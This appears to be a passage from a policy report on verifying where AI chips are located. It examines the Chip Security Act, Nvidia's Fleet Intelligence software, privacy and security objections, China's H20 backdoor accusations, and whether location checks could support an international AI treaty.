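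Nvidia seems to have been more willing to discuss a legal requirement in private. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and a cosponsor of the act, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had assured him they could implement its measures. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm the account. Foster wants the bill to pass, so his recollection alone would be modest evidence, but Nvidia's own product makes it easier to believe.

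On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States. Neoclouds are cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Nvidia was under unusual pressure because Huang was due to testify in the Senate three days later about smuggling, Megaspeed and his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials believe to be a Chinese spy, as Martin reports. Huang testified that he had not believed she was a spy and had never given her confidential information.

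The new requirement addresses smuggling through working cloud companies, one of the two routes in CNAS's simulation. Nvidia could compare the chips such a company bought with those that report to Fleet Intelligence, and ask about any that are missing. The requirement appears to cover companies like Megaspeed, whose processors Nvidia had to count on site.

Shell companies mostly escape the requirement, because a firm that buys a few servers from a reseller is not a neocloud. The announced requirement also does not cover neoclouds in the United States, or manufacturers, universities and governments that buy chips for their own use. Le Monde Informatique's *Nvidia impose la traçabilité de ses GPU IA aux néoclouds étrangers* (2026) describes a measure for AI-specialised cloud providers outside the United States. Nvidia will continue to visit customers' sites after delivery, which may catch some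 of what the software misses.

Fleet Intelligence already monitors more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to Nvidia. The requirement should raise that number, but Nvidia will be checking its own customers, which CSET warned against. The requirement is also company policy, so Nvidia can change it without asking Congress or BIS. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang presented the software as a way to detect and prevent smuggling but conceded that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and promised to share information with the government.

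### Would a legal requirement work, and would it cost sales?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The bill's sponsors had said since its introduction that the technology existed. Fleet Intelligence largely supports their claim where owners cooperate, because the software already runs on more than 100,000 chips. It does not prove that the checks would work if an owner tried to fool them, or that other chip designers could introduce them as quickly.

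The bill gives companies some protection against impossible demands, because Commerce could require only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the act becomes law. But if smugglers learn to defeat those techniques, Commerce would have to assess improvements before requiring them, and under the bill's later versions that requirement might not come until four years after enactment.

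Companies on both sides of the debate have a financial interest in the bill. Chip companies want to protect their sales, while some of the bill's supporters sell location technology and would profit if it were required. These vendors' assurances that the technology is ready deserve as much caution as the association's doubts. The advocacy group FDD Action endorses the bill on national security grounds in *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026), arguing that smuggled chips power AI models developed by Chinese companies and that the bill would make smuggling harder.

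The industry also fears that customers will buy from foreign competitors if American chips come with tracking. The sponsors argue that better checks could increase exports. In the first bill, they wrote that the mechanisms might allow more flexible controls and "larger shipments" to partner countries, since officials would have less reason to fear diversion. Later versions would require Commerce to recommend where it could relax the rules for chips with these safeguards, but would not require it to relax them.

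One seller's reaction suggests that both arguments have some merit. Richard Rudometkin, head of global sales at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that the November licensing rule was "another hurdle" for honest customers who had already passed background checks. But he said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to use it helped those customers get approval. Such customers may find a location check a small burden if it helps them get a licence, but buyers who can choose a comparable chip from another country have less reason to accept one.

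The cost of the checks to companies is also uncertain. The Congressional Budget Office expects the bill's information requirements to cost private companies less than $214 million a year, the legal threshold for an expensive mandate. This estimate does little to address the industry's concern because it excludes the security mechanisms, which federal law treats as conditions for an export licence rather than as mandates.

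Huizenga's June amendment allows for the possibility that the industry is right. Commerce would compare American chips with foreign ones every year. It could waive the requirements if it found that they placed an undue burden on US competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and that its existing export powers could not deal with the supply of competing foreign chips. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis.

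## Would chip owners and foreign governments accept it, and could it support a treaty?

A delay check shows an outside party which chip replied, when, and roughly where it was, but not what data the chip was processing or which model it was training. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, relies heavily on this point and puts the accuracy at about 50 miles (80 km). How much owners have to fear depends on who runs the landmark servers, who keeps the records and whether a failed check can shut a chip down.

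### What the records could show

A single location reading reveals very little, but months of readings from thousands of chips could show whoever holds them how many chips a company runs in a region, when it switched on new ones and when others stopped responding. In the IAPS report, Brass and Aarne count this as a benefit because regulators could spot a large cluster of chips and estimate the size of the model its owner was training. That would work only if the location check were accurate to within a few kilometres. A chip registry would supply the cluster's address without requiring such an accurate check.

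Companies would consider location records commercially sensitive, and a military contractor might consider them secret. Tech Policy Press warns that tracking could end up revealing the locations of sensitive sites.

Private individuals have less at stake. A data-centre chip stays in a rack, so tracking it doesn't track a person as tracking a phone does, and its location doesn't reveal where the people renting it are. The remaining civil-liberties worry is that a government that has made one kind of report compulsory can later demand others. The first version of the Chip Security Act gave some grounds for this worry, since it ordered a study of ways to check what chips were computing.

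Brass and Aarne say their method would not allow "invasive, unilateral monitoring" and would instead let owners make verifiable claims about where their chips are. This is accurate as a description of the messages, because the method works only if the chip answers a ping, and an owner who objects can block the connection. The tracking devices that US investigators have hidden in chip shipments, by contrast, don't need the owner's cooperation.

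But an owner's freedom to refuse matters little if refusing means losing its supply of chips. Foreign neoclouds may soon face that choice, because Nvidia is making Fleet Intelligence compulsory for them. Brass and Aarne also list "region locking" among the ways regulators could respond to a failed check. A region-locked chip stops working, or exchanges data with other chips more slowly, if nobody can verify its location. Their claim holds for a check that an owner starts and can decline, but not for a compulsory system that can disable chips.

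Avellar and Grunewald rate delay checks "Not Invasive", which they define as relying on information that is public or already reported. A continuous stream of signed replies does not meet that definition. The label fits their own version better, in which BIS periodically asks an exporter or owner to start a check with the nearest landmark.

On privacy, the CAIS Action Fund says that companies would hold the location data and alert the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. It adds that chip operators already record each chip's power use and temperature, which can reveal more about their work than a rough location does. That comparison is fair for data the owner keeps, but it is less reassuring when the data goes to the supplier, especially if the owner is foreign and the supplier is an American company that US authorities can subpoena. CSET prefers an independent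 operator, which would take the supplier out of the exchange but would itself hold valuable records. Whoever holds the data could limit the damage from a leak by keeping only a pass or fail for each chip and deleting the timings.

### Would it give attackers a way in?

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a policy group that opposes government-mandated backdoors in encryption, makes the main security argument against the act. American companies sell the same chips at home, to allies and to riskier markets, so an attacker who found a flaw in the reporting mechanism could locate chips in government, military and critical infrastructure systems. If the mechanism could also disable chips, the attacker might use it to shut those systems down, which could endanger lives where hospitals or safety equipment depended on them. Older chips would keep the flaw for years after designers had fixed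 it in new ones.

The group compares the proposal to the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in access for law enforcement. In 1994 a researcher at AT&T found a major flaw in the access feature, and only one commercial phone used the chip.

The CAIS Action Fund replies that a ping needs only a software update, runs separately from the chip's main work and cannot slow or stop it. The owner would control the software, which would use the authenticated channels already used for attestation. Unlike Clipper, which was secret hardware built to let the government read private messages, a ping reads nothing. The fund also says the act forbids kill switches, but the clause only avoids requiring them.

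The reply is mostly convincing for a ping that can only report. An owner who already uses remote attestation would take on little extra exposure if the ping responses were timed. The group's complaint about extra components and power consumption applies to new hardware, not to a software update. The reply is less convincing about stolen location records, because thieves can break into a well-documented channel too.

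The security objection is much stronger for data centres that keep their machines off the internet, because connecting them to answer a ping would create the opening that their owners isolated them to avoid. The later versions of the bill could avoid this problem by allowing audits instead. The objection is strongest against region locking, which the fund's defence does not cover. An attacker who took over a few landmarks could make compliant chips fail their checks. In a system that only reports, the result would be a wasted investigation, but region locking could shut down chips in several countries at once.

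### China's accusations against the H20

Chinese officials raised these fears over the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain security risks in the chip and hand over supporting documents, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). The regulator said it was acting under China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. The Trump administration had reversed a restriction on H20 sales to China weeks earlier.

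The regulator noted, correctly, that US lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips. Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025) takes this to mean the Chip Security Act. But a bill in Congress doesn't show that the chips already have such features. The regulator also claimed that American AI experts, whom it did not name, had revealed that Nvidia had the technology for tracking and remote shutdown.

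Translations of that second claim differ in a way that matters. In Export Compliance Daily's version, Nvidia's chips "have mature tracking and location and remote shutdown technologies". In Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the technologies for computing chips "are already mature", and the German technology news site heise uses similar wording in *“Sophisticated” backdoors*. "Already mature" could mean only that engineers know how to build such features.

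Nvidia denied the accusation the same week. A spokesperson told the Associated Press that its chips had no backdoors giving anyone "a remote way to access or control them" (Fortune, 2025), and the company repeated the denial in its August post. Paul Triolo, a China technology expert at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, said he was "skeptical" that Nvidia had built in a deliberate backdoor and noted that the announcement lacked detail. A reader quoted his remarks in a comment on *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025), a post on a security expert's blog.

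The features known to exist are more limited than those the regulator alleged. Nvidia chips such as the H100 can prove their identity, and a prototype has timed their replies. Nvidia has since developed monitoring software that estimates location, but it announced this openly in December 2025, months after the summons. Nobody has publicly demonstrated an H20 that reports its position without its owner's knowledge, or one that Nvidia can switch off remotely.

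But American researchers had proposed such controls. A RAND report from January 2024 described licences that would limit how much a chip could compute before its owner had to renew them, and Brass and Aarne wrote that regulators might one day lock misbehaving chips remotely. The regulator may have had these proposals in mind when it referred to American experts.

The episode's effect on Chinese purchases is hard to isolate. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, cites it as an early example of diplomatic and commercial backlash but gives no sales figures. The accusation was probably one of several reasons for China to buy less from Nvidia. Beijing had used earlier export controls to justify large investments in domestic chip companies such as Biren and Moore Threads. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing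 Export Control Landscape*, judged that the US decision to sell China the more powerful H200 did not appear to be changing China's push to develop its own AI technology. Even so, a legal requirement for location checks would make similar accusations easier to believe.

### Buyers in other countries

Governments friendly to the United States may also dislike buying equipment that reports to an American company or agency. CSIS expects some buyers in Asia, the Middle East and Europe to look for suppliers with fewer ties to US enforcement, and thinks companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel could benefit. As evidence, it cites Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, which have reconsidered or backed away from buying the American F-35 fighter jet, partly because of concerns about US control through the jet's software.

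The parallel is loose because rising costs and a wish for strategic autonomy also influenced those governments, and buyers of advanced AI chips have few comparable alternatives. The argument will become stronger if competitors catch up.

By contrast, Avellar and Grunewald note that G42, a large AI company in the United Arab Emirates, is developing a scheme to make the use of computing power more transparent across Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on AI supply chains. The scheme would disclose more than a location check does. But a company that depends on American chips has good reason to volunteer, so G42's example is weak evidence of what governments would accept if they had a choice.

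Sometimes the alternative to location checks is a broader export restriction. The CAIS Action Fund argues that without verification Washington will restrict exports to whole regions, which also drives customers towards Chinese suppliers. The November 2026 licensing rule, which covers Malaysia and Singapore, is one such restriction.

Buyers who prefer a location check to a licence refusal may still object to having to explain themselves to a foreign authority. CSIS points out that large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, so a chip that doesn't respond to a check may be a spare. A Malaysian company might then have to answer the US government's questions about spare chips that it owns and has never moved. CSIS would prefer a voluntary system that gives cooperative companies easier access to chips, under standards agreed with allies. It also wants the US National Institute of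 Standards and Technology to review the technology before Congress requires anything. Using local landmark operators and keeping records in the buyer's country might also ease the objection.

### What location checks would add to a treaty

Under an international agreement on AI, governments would have to accept checks from one another. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, distinguishes unilateral verification, such as satellite images and spying, from cooperative verification, in which a state actively demonstrates that it is keeping its promises. A delay check is cooperative because the chip's owner has to let the chip respond.

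*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how governments might keep track of AI chips. Each country would declare its data centres, count the AI chips in them and keep a registry. Foreign inspectors would visit and look for a random sample of the registered chips. Cameras and guarded exits would make it hard to remove chips between visits. Nuclear arms treaties have used similar measures. All of this is technically possible now, but governments would have to let the inspectors in.

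Delay checks could supplement these visits. If a chip stopped replying, or began to reply too slowly, inspectors would have a reason to return before the next scheduled visit. A state might accept delay checks more readily than permanent cameras, since the checks don't require access to the building and may reveal only a chip's general location.

Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of ping-based tracking as "High", meaning that they knew of no major technological hurdle, and estimate that it would take two to four years to design and put in place. They give the same rating to a chip registry and to the counting of chips by inspectors, and estimate less than a year for each. For all these ratings, they assume worldwide political will like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They call their assumptions "very optimistic" and have low confidence in most of the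 estimates. Nvidia announced its location software about a year after they published, which supports their view of the basic technique but doesn't show whether it could withstand a government's attempts to defeat it.

### Where a treaty is harder than export enforcement

A government that wanted to cheat would be a far stronger opponent than a smuggler. Scher and Thiergart assume that it might spend billions of dollars and would have the chips in its own laboratories. It could try to extract the chips' keys, and they think existing chips would probably not withstand the attempt. One remedy is to seal each chip in an enclosure that contains a small security processor and destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this would take one to two years to develop and about another year to produce and fit to existing chips.

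A treaty between the United States and China would also require a more precise check than export controls do. Export enforcers need to know that a chip is not in China, and an accuracy of 20 to 50 miles is enough for that. A treaty would allow chips in both countries, so inspectors would want to know that the chips had stayed at their declared sites. The same accuracy would not be enough for this, because a government could move chips to a secret building across town without changing the result much.

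Undeclared chips would not appear in the system. Millions of AI chips were already in use when Scher and Thiergart wrote, and they knew of no central record of them. New chips are easier to track because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones, but inspectors would need access to those factories, including any in China, to register each chip before it left. Secret data centres are hard to find from outside, though Scher and Thiergart think searches might work for sites with more than 50,000 chips.

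Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem. Avellar and Grunewald recall that the International Atomic Energy Agency failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s, partly because it focused on inspecting individual facilities. The agency later began to consider a wider range of information about each country's nuclear capabilities.

Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to train a large model across many data centres with little loss of efficiency, so a treaty would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones.

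To verify a treaty that banned very large training runs, for example, inspectors would need evidence of what chips were doing as well as where they were. They could repeat part of a declared computation in a data centre that both sides trusted and compare the results. They could also limit the connections between groups of perhaps 128 chips, so that the groups could answer users' questions but could not efficiently train a large model together. Harack and colleagues conclude that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but probably could after five years of serious effort. Location checks would help inspectors find the chips to inspect.

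Both sides would also have to trust the landmark servers. A landmark 1,000 km from a chip can't show that the chip is any closer than that, so useful landmarks would have to be near the data centres, inside the inspected state, which could tamper with them. The two governments could build the servers jointly and examine each other's equipment, but they would need to trust the chips to a similar degree. Scher and Thiergart expect each side to worry that the other has planted a backdoor, as China suspected with the H20.

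They also suggest an approach that would not require knowing where each chip was. If chips had very secure controls, an international regulator could issue operating licences remotely. Governments would then have to accept a form of remote control over their chips, though no single country would hold that control.

### Export enforcement as a trial

Avellar and Grunewald argue that export controls offer a chance to test verification methods that later AI agreements may need, and that doing so would help enforcement immediately. One historical reason to start early, which Harack and colleagues note, is that new ways of verifying missiles towards the end of the Cold War widened the options for arms control and eventually made possible the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces.

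Export enforcement would be a useful test of location verification before a treaty relied on it. Officials would learn how often legitimately located chips fail the check, how accurate a registry stays after repeated resales, and which tricks smugglers try first. Better enforcement would also leave fewer chips unaccounted for when negotiations began, which matters because diverted chips are hard to trace or recover.

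But the trial would omit reciprocity, the hardest part of a treaty. In export enforcement, the United States writes the rules, American companies supply the chips, and the aim is to keep those chips out of China. American officials would not learn whether they could tolerate Chinese landmarks beside American data centres. China might also see location checks as a weapon against it and be less willing to accept them in a treaty. The controls give China another reason to make its own chips, which would be outside any system run by Nvidia or BIS, although Tang and Tran's assessment suggests that it would try to make them anyway.
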